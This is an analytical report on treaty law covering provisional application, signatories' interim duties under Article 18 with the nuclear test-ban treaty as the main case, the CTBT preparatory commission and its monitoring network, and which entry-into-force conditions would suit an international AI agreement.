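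A fixed end date for provisional application seems to help get treaties ratified on time. Belarus and Kazakhstan deposited their ratifications of the armed forces treaty on 30 October 1992. Because of the ten-day wait, the deadline was 4 November if the treaty was to enter into force before the 120 days of provisional application ran out. Four years later the same states changed the treaty's limits for Europe's northern and southern edges and applied part of the change provisionally, with an end date eventually set at 15 May 1997. The US Senate approved the change on 14 May. Britain and the European Union applied their trade agreement provisionally from January 2021, extended the period once to the end of April, and completed ratification just in time.

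The deadlines may not have caused these ratifications, even though the timing was close, because negotiators tend to choose dates they expect to meet. On the day the 120-day agreement was signed, the White House already expected the armed forces treaty to enter into force that autumn, according to Fitzwater's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (1992). Deadlines also become less effective if states keep extending them, as they did under the Open Skies Treaty.

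Withholding a treaty's benefits until it takes effect can also give governments a reason to ratify. During the Senate debate on New START, the Obama administration argued that the United States had gone a year without inspectors in Russia and would get them back only by ratifying. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. If inspections had applied from signature, the administration would have lost that argument, although both countries would have known more about each other's weapons in the meantime. Such an incentive does not guarantee quick ratification. Russia took more than nine years to ratify the Open Skies Treaty, even though it could not demand observation flights until it did.

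Applying a treaty early can also weaken a holdout's bargaining position. A 2004 reform of the European Court of Human Rights needed ratification by every member of the Council of Europe, and by the end of 2006 only Russia had not ratified it. In May 2009 the members agreed that willing states could apply the main changes to cases against themselves, so Russia could no longer deny the reform to everyone else. Russia ratified nine months later. The early start was at most part of the reason, because Russia had also received assurances about how the court would work.

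## What must a state that has signed but not ratified refrain from doing?

Provisional application needs an agreement of its own, but signing a treaty is enough to trigger the interim duty in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. A signatory does not yet have to carry out the treaty, but it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty matters for a few years at most for most treaties, but it has mattered for thirty years for the test-ban treaty, because the United States, Russia and China have all signed and none has a ratification in place.

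### When the duty starts and ends

Article 18 has separate rules for two groups of states (quoted in full in Kritsiotis, *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*). Paragraph (a) covers states that have signed a treaty subject to ratification. Their duty begins at signature and lasts until they make clear that they do not intend to become parties. Paragraph (b) covers states that have ratified a treaty that is not yet in force. Their duty lasts until the treaty takes effect, but it lapses if entry into force is "unduly delayed".

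The International Law Commission proposed a broader rule in its 1966 draft. The draft also covered states that had only agreed to negotiate, while talks continued, and it prohibited acts "tending to frustrate" a treaty's object. At the Vienna conference, governments removed the rule for negotiating states and prohibited only acts that "would defeat" the object and purpose, which is harder to prove.

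The United States has signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, so Article 18 can bind it only as customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. American governments have acted as if they were bound, writing to the UN to end the duty when they no longer wanted to be held to a signature.

### What does it mean to defeat a treaty's purpose?

The Convention uses the phrase "object and purpose" seven times but never defines it. Lawyers have read the interim duty in three main ways:

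- On the bad-faith reading, a signatory breaches the duty if it acts in order to deprive the others of what the treaty promises them. An international court took roughly this view in 1926, when it considered German state property sold between the signing of the Treaty of Versailles and its entry into force. Germany could still sell, the judges held, unless it misused that right.
- On the impossibility reading, a signatory may do anything that leaves it able to perform the treaty later.
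- On the core-bargain reading, a signatory may not do the main thing that the treaty exists to stop, even if it could stop later.

Suppose a government signs the Mine Ban Convention and buys 50,000 mines before ratifying. The impossibility reading allows the purchase, because parties have four years to destroy their stocks and the government could still comply. The core-bargain reading forbids it, because the convention exists to end the supply and use of mines. Under the bad-faith reading, the answer depends on the government's motive. A government that stocks up because the ban is coming is in breach, but one that replaces worn-out mines on a dangerous border may not be.

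Angola went further by continuing to lay mines in its civil war after signing the mine-ban convention in December 1997. It ratified only in 2002, and campaigners accused it of breaching Article 18. If Article 18 bars only acts that would make later compliance impossible, Angola had a defence, because the mine-ban convention gives parties ten years to clear mined land.

That result shows that the impossibility reading offers little protection when a treaty is a ban, since a state can nearly always start obeying a ban later. The bad-faith reading requires proof of motives that governments hide. The core-bargain reading fits bans best, but under it a state that signs a treaty with one main prohibition must already respect that prohibition, which makes signing much like ratifying.

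### Would a nuclear test breach the duty?

The test-ban treaty is an extreme case because its main rule is a single prohibition on any nuclear explosion. One test by a signatory is a breach on the core-bargain reading but looks lawful on the impossibility reading, since the state could still stop testing on the day the treaty took effect. However, Koplow describes the treaty's longer-term aim as restricting improvements in nuclear weapons, so a test is arguably a breach even on the impossibility reading, because the state would keep what it learned.

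In September 2016 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states affirmed in a joint statement that a nuclear explosion "would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT". Eight days later the UN Security Council cited the statement in *Resolution 2310 (2016)*.

The UN Security Council only "notes" the statement in its resolution, which it adopted by 14 votes to none, with one abstention. Koplow (2023), in *Russia, the CTBT, and International Law*, therefore goes too far in calling the statement authoritative and writing that the entire Council endorsed it. In the same resolution, the Council observes that moratoria on testing lack the permanent and legally binding effect that the treaty would have if it were in force.

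The cautious wording probably reflects a dispute in Washington. Bob Corker, the Republican who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, argued that the "object and purpose" language would in effect submit the United States to a treaty that was not in force. According to the Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, a trade newsletter, Republicans filed bills to cut off American funding for the treaty's preparatory commission if the Council affirmed even a "purported obligation" of this kind. The American Institute of Physics reported the Obama administration's reply that it was seeking only a political statement from the five powers.

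Corker identified a real difficulty with the core-bargain reading. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, answered that banning nuclear tests is plainly the treaty's object and purpose. Signature is also weaker than ratification, because a signatory does not have to accept on-site inspections and can end its duty with a letter.

A political statement can still be evidence of what governments think the law requires. After the 2016 statement, any of the five would find it hard to argue that a test would not defeat the treaty's purpose. Other signatories did not make the statement, and whether the duty bars them from testing is less settled than campaigners suggest. Kimball (2025), in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, treats all 187 signatories of the time as legally bound to respect the treaty's central purpose. Carlson (2019) writes that most people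 think the duty covers testing but that this is "not universally accepted".

There is also some disagreement about what counts as an explosion. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) reports that the negotiators meant any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small. The Arms Control Association maintains that all five recognised nuclear powers share this understanding. But *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) cites a Russian definition that apparently starts at an energy release equal to one tonne of TNT. It also quotes CIA reports from 1999 on a Russian official who thought smaller "hydronuclear" experiments were compatible with the treaty. A signatory that holds this view could carry out such experiments and deny that its duty applied to them.

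### Is thirty years an undue delay?

A treaty that opened for signature in 1996 and has no prospect of taking effect soon has been unduly delayed by any ordinary standard. Koplow accepts that a state could perhaps argue this. But the exception for undue delay appears only in paragraph (b) of Article 18, so only states that have ratified can make the argument.

| State | Position in October 2026 | Interim duty |
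|---|---|---|
| Britain, France | Signed and ratified | Yes, unless entry into force is unduly delayed |
| United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel | Signed | Yes, until they make clear that they will not join |
| Russia | Signed, ratification withdrawn in 2023 | Probably the same as the United States |
| India, Pakistan, North Korea | Not signed | None |

The exception therefore matters mainly to Britain and France, the only nuclear-armed states with a ratification in place. It might not release even them from the obligation, because they are also signatories and have never announced that they will not join. No court or committee is responsible for deciding when a delay becomes undue, and other governments could argue that this one is not, because states are still ratifying, as Tonga did in July 2026.

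A signatory might argue that its duty should also fade with time. The text gives little support for this, because the drafters put a limit on delay in only one of the two paragraphs. The United States took fifty years to ratify the Geneva Protocol, and the Stimson Center points out that the presidents who showed no interest in ratifying it during that time did not withdraw the signature.

Russia's position is less certain because neither the test-ban treaty nor the Vienna Convention provides for withdrawing a ratification before a treaty takes effect, though the UN Secretary-General has occasionally allowed it. Russia complained about the American failure to ratify and about activity at the American test site, but it did not argue that the treaty's entry into force had been unduly delayed.

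Koplow thinks Russia's withdrawal of its ratification did not show that it no longer intends to join the test ban, which would end its duty as a signatory. President Putin said he wanted parity with the United States, which is still a signatory. Russia's practice supports Koplow's view. In 2016 Russia formally notified the Secretary-General that it would not become a party to the Rome Statute, so it knew how to end a signatory's duty but did not do so for the test ban. By withdrawing its ratification, Russia also gave up the argument that undue delay in the treaty's entry into force had ended its duty.

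### American statements since October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing to begin "immediately". Within days his energy secretary said that the tests would not include nuclear explosions. Putin then told his officials to prepare options for testing, although his spokesman said that Russia would keep to its moratorium unless the United States tested. That autumn the United States voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty, which passed by 168 votes to one.

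In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, publicly accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The treaty's stations recorded two small seismic events that day, but both were far below the level, equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT, at which the network can reliably identify a nuclear explosion. US officials say they have other evidence.

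None of this puts the United States in breach of Article 18, which prohibits acts and not threats. The government's actions have also been lawful. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and aimed to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026) reported that Washington was pressing China to agree to mutual visits to nuclear sites.

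The president's directive on testing still stands, however. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) describes an internal NNSA plan from February to carry out the directive before the end of 2028. In March, DiNanno was "still assessing", according to *State Department arms control head* (Salem, 2026).

DiNanno's accusation makes American testing harder to defend legally. He said China had hidden its test because it knew that such tests "violate test ban commitments". Like the United States, China has signed the test-ban treaty but not ratified it. If China's signature and moratorium commit it not to test, the same is true of the United States.

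Schneider, a former Pentagon official, defends the order by arguing that tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes would let China develop advanced warheads while the United States does nothing comparable. That could be a reason to leave the treaty, but it does not entitle a signatory to test. The United States could perhaps claim a right to test in response to a Chinese or Russian breach, but it has not publicly made that argument and would have to prove the breach first.

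### Ending the duty by letter

A government can easily free itself from the obligations of signature by declaring that it does not intend to join the treaty. President Clinton signed the Rome Statute on 31 December 2000, the last day it was open for signature. In May 2002 the Bush administration wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and so had no legal obligations arising from its signature. It then persuaded about a hundred governments to promise not to hand Americans over to the International Criminal Court. Without the letter, that campaign might have looked like an attempt to defeat the statute's purpose. The Trump administration sent a similar letter about the Arms Trade Treaty in July 2019.

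People often call this "unsigning", but the signature stays on the record and a later government can still ratify. Article 18 doesn't require a particular form, reasons or a notice period.

No American government has sent such a letter about the test ban. In 2018 the first Trump administration stated that it "will not seek ratification". The Heritage Foundation's *Alleged Russian Violations of Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Make New Case* argued that this came "within a whisker" of unsigning and urged the government to unsign. In explaining its 2025 vote, the United States said only that it is "not currently pursuing" ratification. That leaves open the possibility of ratifying later, so the duty probably still applies.

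The Bush administration also opposed the test-ban treaty but, apparently for political reasons, sent no letter saying that the United States would not ratify it. The Stimson Center suggests that the administration expected an outcry at home and abroad, had no plans to test and did not want to encourage others to do so. If a later president decided to test, a letter sent the day before would remove most of the legal objection under Article 18, so the duty's main effect is to make a government announce its change of policy openly.

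### Restraint without a duty, and tests before one

States sometimes observe an unratified treaty after any legal duty to do so has probably ended. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, would have limited each to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the treaty never took effect. President Reagan had campaigned against it and did not intend to ratify it, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

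Because of this promise, Reagan decided in 1985 to dismantle an older missile submarine when a new one would have taken the United States over one of the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union stayed just inside the limit on land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never made the cut to 2,250, and the United States accused it of other violations. The United States deliberately exceeded a limit in November 1986, almost a year after the treaty would have expired.

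This restraint probably lasted because each government could count most of the other's launchers by satellite and wanted to keep the other from building more. The moratorium on nuclear testing depends on a similar exchange, but very small tests are much harder to detect than launchers, so suspicion can undermine it even if nobody has cheated.

France and China finished their nuclear testing before they signed the test ban. France ended a three-year moratorium and held six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, partly to check a new warhead and to collect data for computer simulations. China held four tests in 1995 and 1996, the last during the final weeks of the talks. According to IPPNW, the two countries' announcements strained the negotiations.

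Neither France nor China broke Article 18, because the treaty did not open for signature until September 1996. They might have broken the rule in the Commission's 1966 draft, since both were taking part in the negotiations. But a stricter rule could also have kept them away from the talks. In August 1995 France backed a ban on even the smallest explosions, knowing it could finish its test series first, and China stopped testing for good once it had finished its own. The drawback was that India could point to two more sets of freshly tested weapons that the treaty would leave in place.

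A treaty that limits quantities can discourage this rush by basing its limits on levels from a year that has already passed, as the Montreal Protocol did with 1986. A test ban has no equivalent, because a state keeps whatever it learned from tests before it signed.

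## What can an interim body do before its treaty takes effect?

In 1996 the test-ban treaty's signatories set up a preparatory commission, which has built most of the treaty's monitoring network without waiting for the missing ratifications.

### An organisation created by signatures alone

Signatories usually create a preparatory commission by resolution, which needs no ratification. Eight weeks after the test-ban treaty opened for signature, the states that had signed it met in New York and adopted CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996). It contains the main things an organisation needs in order to work:

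- The commission has "standing as an international organization", so it can make agreements in its own name.
- Every state that signs the treaty becomes a member.
- Members pay annual dues based on the UN scale. A member that has not paid within 365 days of receiving the bill loses its vote until it pays.
- The commission appoints an executive secretary and other staff, who must be citizens of signatory states.
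- The host country gives the commission and its staff the legal privileges they need to work independently.

Austria agreed to host the commission, whose secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March 1997, according to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*. It is separate from the UN but works with it under the UN General Assembly's *Agreement to Regulate the Relationship* (2000).

It started slowly. More than 100 states took part in the first session in November 1996, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. They were expected to approve a four-month programme costing up to $4 million, but adjourned without deciding anything of substance.

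Lawyers still argue about what entitles the commission to run a network for a treaty that is not in force. Giovannini quotes the international lawyer Masahiko Asada, who calls the situation "really unique". The resolution, together with nearly thirty years of members paying dues and hosting stations under it, is a firmer basis than the usual answer, Article IV of the treaty. Article IV requires the verification system to be ready on the day the treaty takes effect. That explains why signatories had to start building early, but Article IV is not in force either.

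Carlson concludes that the members meant to bind themselves to these preparations, and suggests that taking part may limit a state's freedom to renounce the treaty. The second claim is doubtful, because the resolution has no rule on leaving.

### A network in provisional operation

When complete, the International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The table uses figures from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A certified station meets all the technical requirements.

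| Type of station | What it picks up | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Shock waves in the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, reported on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the atmosphere | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
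| Total | | 321 | 293 |

Of the 28 stations not yet certified, eight are built and work on 13 has not begun. Progress is now slow. Carlson counted 297 certified stations and laboratories in March 2019, and there were 307 by the end of 2025.

The commission needs each host country's cooperation to bring in equipment and repair it. Fifty of the 89 host countries have signed an agreement or arrangement for this, and 42 of these are in force. Among other things, they exempt the commission from taxes and customs duties. Indonesia's took effect only in 2025, thirteen years after the country ratified the treaty. Host countries must also pay to run the auxiliary seismic stations themselves. Some poorer ones struggle to do this, and the European Union and a few governments help them.

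The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there looks for signals that several stations recorded from the same event, and analysts check the results and publish a bulletin. Signatories receive both the raw data and the analysis. Governments, not the data centre, decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. In October 2006, 22 seismic stations recorded the first test, although many of the network's stations were not yet in place. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions release. When North Korea tested again in February 2013, signatories had the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. A Japanese station detected xenon 55 days after the explosion.

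The network could not confirm that North Korea's second test, in May 2009, was nuclear. Sixty-one seismic stations recorded it, but none of the network's stations found radioactive gas. Seismic data can usually distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but they can't prove that an explosion was nuclear. Few people doubted the test because North Korea had announced it. If a government denied testing, inspectors might have to visit the site to find out.

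The network can also help clear a country of suspicion. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025), the commission's head, Robert Floyd, told a UN meeting in September 2025 that the network's data had helped to disprove rumours that earthquakes in Iran were nuclear tests. Twenty-two states also have agreements to receive the data for tsunami warnings, which gives governments with little interest in nuclear testing a reason to support the network.

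### Who pays for a treaty that is not in force?

The commission has 325 staff and a 2026 budget of $80.6 million plus €58.7 million, which it counts as $139.3 million by treating a euro as equal to a dollar. The total is the same as in 2025, so inflation reduces what the commission can buy. The European Union has warned that the frozen budget could harm the upkeep of the stations, many of which are ageing. In 2025 the commission was working on or had finished 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment at certified facilities.

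Giovannini reports that building and running the network had cost nearly $1 billion by 2021, compared with early estimates of roughly $80 million. She argues that governments find it easier to justify paying for new stations than for repairs, especially when the treaty is unlikely to take effect. This warning about money looks better founded than her concern about staffing. She reported difficulty in filling technical posts, but the vacancy rate had fallen below 5 per cent by 2025.

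By the end of 2025 the commission had collected about 84 per cent of that year's dues, compared with about 95 per cent a year earlier. According to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026), 104 states had paid in full, not including the United States. By 23 August 2026, 95 states had paid that year's dues in full. The United States was again missing from the CTBTO's list of those states, and China had paid only part. The European Union has asked the secretariat to explain how it will deal with the shortfall.

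The penalty for not paying is weak. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States, which was responsible for nearly a quarter of the budget, lost its vote in May 2007 because it owed $38 million. But the commission tries to decide everything by consensus and votes only if that fails, so a state that loses its vote loses little influence.

A treaty body can still run short of money after its treaty enters into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention is in force, but in November 2026 its organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid US dues. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the organisation might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

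### Why the commission cannot send inspectors

Once the treaty is in force, any party will be able to request an inspection of a suspected test site. At least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must approve the request. Until the treaty takes effect, there are no parties and no council, so nobody can order an inspection. States also cannot use the treaty's formal procedures for asking another state to explain a suspicious event.

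The 1996 resolution allows the commission only to prepare for inspections, by writing a manual, training inspectors, and buying and testing equipment. The commission held a full rehearsal in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, its first since one in Jordan in 2014. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 experts took part and the commission shipped in about 150 tonnes of equipment. "Surrogate" inspectors nominated by signatories searched for planted sites across about 900 square kilometres, close to the 1,000 that the treaty allows for a real inspection. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) puts the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars.

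Signatories have good reasons to accept this limit. A distant seismic station measures waves that cross borders, so it reveals little that a government could have kept secret, but an inspection brings foreigners onto what may be a weapons site. A state that has only signed has not agreed to that, and a government that allowed inspections without its legislature's approval would face the complaint that Republican senators made about the Security Council resolution in 2016. Britain and France, which have ratified, would have little reason to open their sites while the United States, Russia and China kept theirs closed.

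Carlson reports that some members questioned whether preparing for entry into force should include even routine data sharing. He answers that staff can't learn to run the system without practising on real events. Most members seem to agree, but they send their data voluntarily. In August 2019, after an explosion during a weapons test in northern Russia, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. When asked about this, a Russian deputy foreign minister pointed out that Russia was not obliged to send the data.

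According to Giovannini, the commission also cannot add new kinds of monitoring before the treaty takes effect. The negotiators left out satellites, for example, because they were too expensive in the 1990s. The commission can still improve its software. In 2025 its technical working group approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to produce the first list of events that analysts check.

Governments could fill part of the gap by agreement. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to adopt voluntary measures at their former test sites to show that they are not testing. Campaigners first proposed this in 2005, when some governments dismissed it as premature. Visits under such measures would help only if the suspected state agreed to them, whereas the treaty, once in force, would oblige it to admit inspectors.

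### Preparing for a known date

The commission that prepared for the Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar legal basis but existed for a much shorter time. Signatories created it by a resolution in Paris in January 1993, and it first met in The Hague the following month. It drafted inspection procedures, rules for protecting companies' secrets and forms for declaring chemicals. Once the 65th ratification set the convention's start date, the commission used the 180-day wait to recruit and train the first inspectors. They began work in June 1997, weeks after the convention took effect.

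The test-ban commission cannot plan like this, because it has to keep training inspectors for a treaty that may never take effect. Some of them will retire without carrying out a real inspection.

Knowing the date did not settle political disputes, however. The chemical weapons commission left a list of unresolved questions for the first conference of the parties in May 1997. One was how dilute a mixture containing certain dangerous chemicals had to be before a factory could leave it out of its declarations. Governments with large chemical industries had money at stake, and delegates could always leave the question to the parties, who settled the last part of it only in 2009. A commission can write a training course or test equipment without much controversy, but it has no special power to make governments agree on what the treaty requires of them.

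### Aviation, trade and the high seas

When governments set up the modern system of civil aviation, they used a separate treaty to create an interim body. In Chicago in December 1944, they signed a permanent convention, which needed ratification, and an interim agreement, which governments could simply accept. The interim agreement took effect in June 1945 and created the Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization in Montreal.

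The provisional organisation could only advise governments. Airlines were starting regular flights across the Atlantic and needed common rules, so it drafted technical standards, and a conference it held in 1946 arranged for a chain of weather ships in the North Atlantic. The interim agreement limited the organisation to three years, but it lasted less than two because the permanent convention took effect in April 1947 and the new organisation took over its work.

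In March 1948, delegates in Havana created an interim commission for the International Trade Organization, but the parent body never came into being. The commission survived by staffing the 1947 tariff agreement, whose officials formally worked for the commission until 1995.

The preparatory commission for the 2023 high seas agreement is closer to a series of meetings than to an organisation. The UN General Assembly created it in April 2024 and opened it to all UN members, including those that had not signed the agreement. It has no separate staff, because the UN's ocean law office acts as its secretariat. It drafts rules of procedure, financial arrangements and plans for a permanent secretariat, which the parties can adopt at their first conference. It cannot create protected areas at sea, which is one of the agreement's main purposes.

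The agreement took effect in January 2026, but the commission met again that spring because the parties have until January 2027 to hold their first conference. Under the test-ban resolution, that treaty's commission would also continue after entry into force, until the first conference of the parties has finished.

### Does a working interim body remove the reason to ratify?

Critics can point out that the United States, as a signatory, already receives the network's data, takes part in the commission's decisions and can have its citizens on the staff. Giovannini notes that Washington came to value the network because it supplies information that American monitoring cannot match. Ratification would give the United States the right to request inspections, but would also legally bind it not to test. A government that mainly wants the data therefore has little reason to ratify. Bjertén reports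 that Germany has called the network a "smoke detector" that benefits signatories and non-signatories alike.

Lassina Zerbo, who led the commission until 2021, made the opposite argument. "There is no better way to convince people to ratify", he said in 2016, than to show them a monitoring system that works. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, many opponents doubted that anyone could detect cheating, and the monitoring network barely existed. It is now 91 per cent complete and has detected every test that North Korea has announced. That has weakened that objection, except for very small explosions, but the Senate has not voted again. Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Colombia and Indonesia, all Annex 2 states, ratified between 2003 and 2012 while the network was growing. None of them has nuclear weapons, and there is no evidence that the network persuaded them to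 ratify.

The record doesn't support the critics much better. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, so they have no right to the commission's data, yet none has joined in thirty years to get it. So refusing the data to signatories until they ratified would probably have produced few extra ratifications. Most holdouts stay out because of their rivals or their own weapons, and a monitoring network can't change those reasons.

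The trade commission lasted so long because the plan for a permanent organisation failed within about two years. The commission probably did little to cause that failure, so its long life is weaker evidence for the critics than it seems.

A time limit would not suit every interim body. The aviation body finished before its three-year limit, but governments urgently wanted the aviation convention, and no nuclear rivalry stood in its way. If the test-ban commission had had the same limit, it would have closed in November 1999, a month after the Senate's vote. Governments would then have had to rely on their own instruments and those of earthquake researchers when North Korea began testing seven years later.

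## Which entry conditions would suit an AI agreement?

Anyone drafting an AI agreement can learn from the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024, but more than two years later it had not entered into force.

### One ratification in two years

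According to Eunews, the convention needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect three months after they are deposited. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a government record, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union.

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. The convention therefore still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Even if all four had arrived on 23 October, the convention could not have taken effect before late January 2027.

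Fifteen of the 21 signatories are Council of Europe member states, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately. The EU has declared that the convention will apply throughout its territory in matters within its powers, so EU ratification counts as one even though it covers 27 countries.

The treaty's demands are too light to explain the delay. According to a Council of Europe guide, parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. The convention also leaves out defence and most research, and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) traces these exemptions to the negotiations, which the United States and the European Commission dominated. The United States wanted rules mainly for governments' own use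 of AI. European negotiators accepted a looser text in exchange for wide membership, knowing that the EU's AI Act would still bind companies in Europe.

That concession has so far secured the United States' signature but not its ratification. China did not take part in the talks. As with the Biological Weapons Convention, a low threshold has not brought the treaty into force quickly.

Some websites report that the convention is already in force or about to be. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives a start date of 1 November 2025 and lists Britain, France and Norway as having ratified. Britain and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France has done neither. Another page, *Global Artificial Intelligence Treaty Ratification* (2026), announced a "critical mass of ratifications" on 7 March 2026, when there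 were none. An official treaty record shows that both claims are false.

### What the published drafts require

Unlike the Council of Europe's convention, several unofficial drafts would limit how powerful AI systems may become. They would cap the computation used to train a system, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the training takes.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a short treaty of this kind in 2023. It would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train and regulate those above 10²¹. It would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. Iceland and Uruguay, for example, could bring it into force, and if no other state joined within a year, they would hold the first review of the ban's threshold by themselves.

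The draft gives states that ratify after entry into force 30 days to prepare, but it does not mention states that ratify during the 60-day waiting period, as Benin did during the Prohibition Treaty's. They would presumably be bound on the same day as the first two, so a state that ratified on day 59 would have one day to prepare, while one that ratified on day 61 would have 30.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a much longer draft in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, restrict some research, and move all but the smallest groups of AI chips to monitored sites.

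The draft agreement's main deadlines run from its entry into force. Each party has 120 days to find its AI chips, move them to declared sites and register them, and the first review conference comes after three years. But as MIRI's *Summary* describes them, none of the fifteen articles specifies when the agreement enters into force.

Without such a clause, the default rule in Article 24 would require ratification by every negotiating state. If the United States and China wrote the text alone, both would have to ratify, which is probably what MIRI intends. If twenty states drew up and adopted the text, all twenty would have to ratify. Even if each independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the agreement would have only a 36 per cent chance of taking effect.

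In practice the MIRI draft depends on both the United States and China joining, whatever its entry-into-force conditions. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and all decisions need a unanimous vote of an executive council that at first consists of those two countries. If the agreement took effect without China, nobody could approve a training run.

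The missing clause also creates a problem for states that join later. The 120 days run from the entry into force of "the Agreement", with no separate period for each new party. On a literal reading, a state that joined 200 days after entry into force would have missed its first deadline before it became a party. One sentence giving each state its own 120 days would solve this.

A third proposal is less restrictive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty, under which developers could train models above a computing threshold only with rigorous oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits of the models and of their developers' security and management. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

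Such a treaty would need institutes able to do this work from the first day. Scholefield and colleagues list existing institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Drafters could therefore require a few of the first members to have a working institute, just as the Convention on Nuclear Safety required 17 of its first 22 members to have a working reactor. Officials could easily check this condition, and no single state could block the treaty.

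### Does the design of a treaty affect ratification?

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that drafting matters less than negotiators think. It examines the "ratification gap", the states that have signed an agreement without ratifying it. The team worked for two days in April 2026 with a database of 128 arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

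They tested whether the gap was related to three features of an agreement:

- how intrusive its verification is, judged by the number of verification methods it uses
- whether it has procedures for dealing with violations and disputes
- whether it is bilateral or multilateral

None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. Agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak. The Arms Trade Treaty had the largest absolute gap, at 33 states, although the study's data note gives a more recent figure of 25.

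Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that domestic politics is the main obstacle. Their data cannot show what causes the gap, so they rely on earlier research and on cases such as the two-thirds majority required in the US Senate. The conclusion is plausible, and it fits Russia's delay over the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Senate's rejection of the test ban.

The study did not test entry conditions, so it does not show that they are unimportant. The gap between signatures and ratifications is also a poor measure of whether a treaty works. About 5 per cent of the test-ban treaty's signatories have not ratified it, a much smaller share than for the Prohibition Treaty. Yet only the Prohibition Treaty is in force, because the test ban requires ratification by specific states and some of them have not ratified. An entry condition may do little to persuade a government to ratify, but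 it determines whether the treaty can take effect for other states if that government refuses.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that an AI company, unlike an army, can move to a country with laxer rules. They cite Meta's decision to withhold a model from the EU as a possible sign of this. States that stay outside an AI agreement could therefore attract some of the work it restricts, which makes it more important than for an arms treaty which states are missing when it takes effect.

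### Five conditions and four outcomes

The table applies five possible entry conditions to four situations. In the second and third situations, every state except the one named has ratified. The last row uses Kyoto's 55 per cent threshold and the estimates of computing power discussed below.

| Condition | Only the United States and China ratify | All but the United States | All but China | Sixty states, without either |
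|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two states | In force | In force | In force | In force |
| Any sixty states | Not in force | In force | In force | In force |
| The United States and China | In force | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force |
| Those two and the main chip-supply states | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force |
| States with 55 per cent of AI computing power | In force | Not in force | In force | Not in force |

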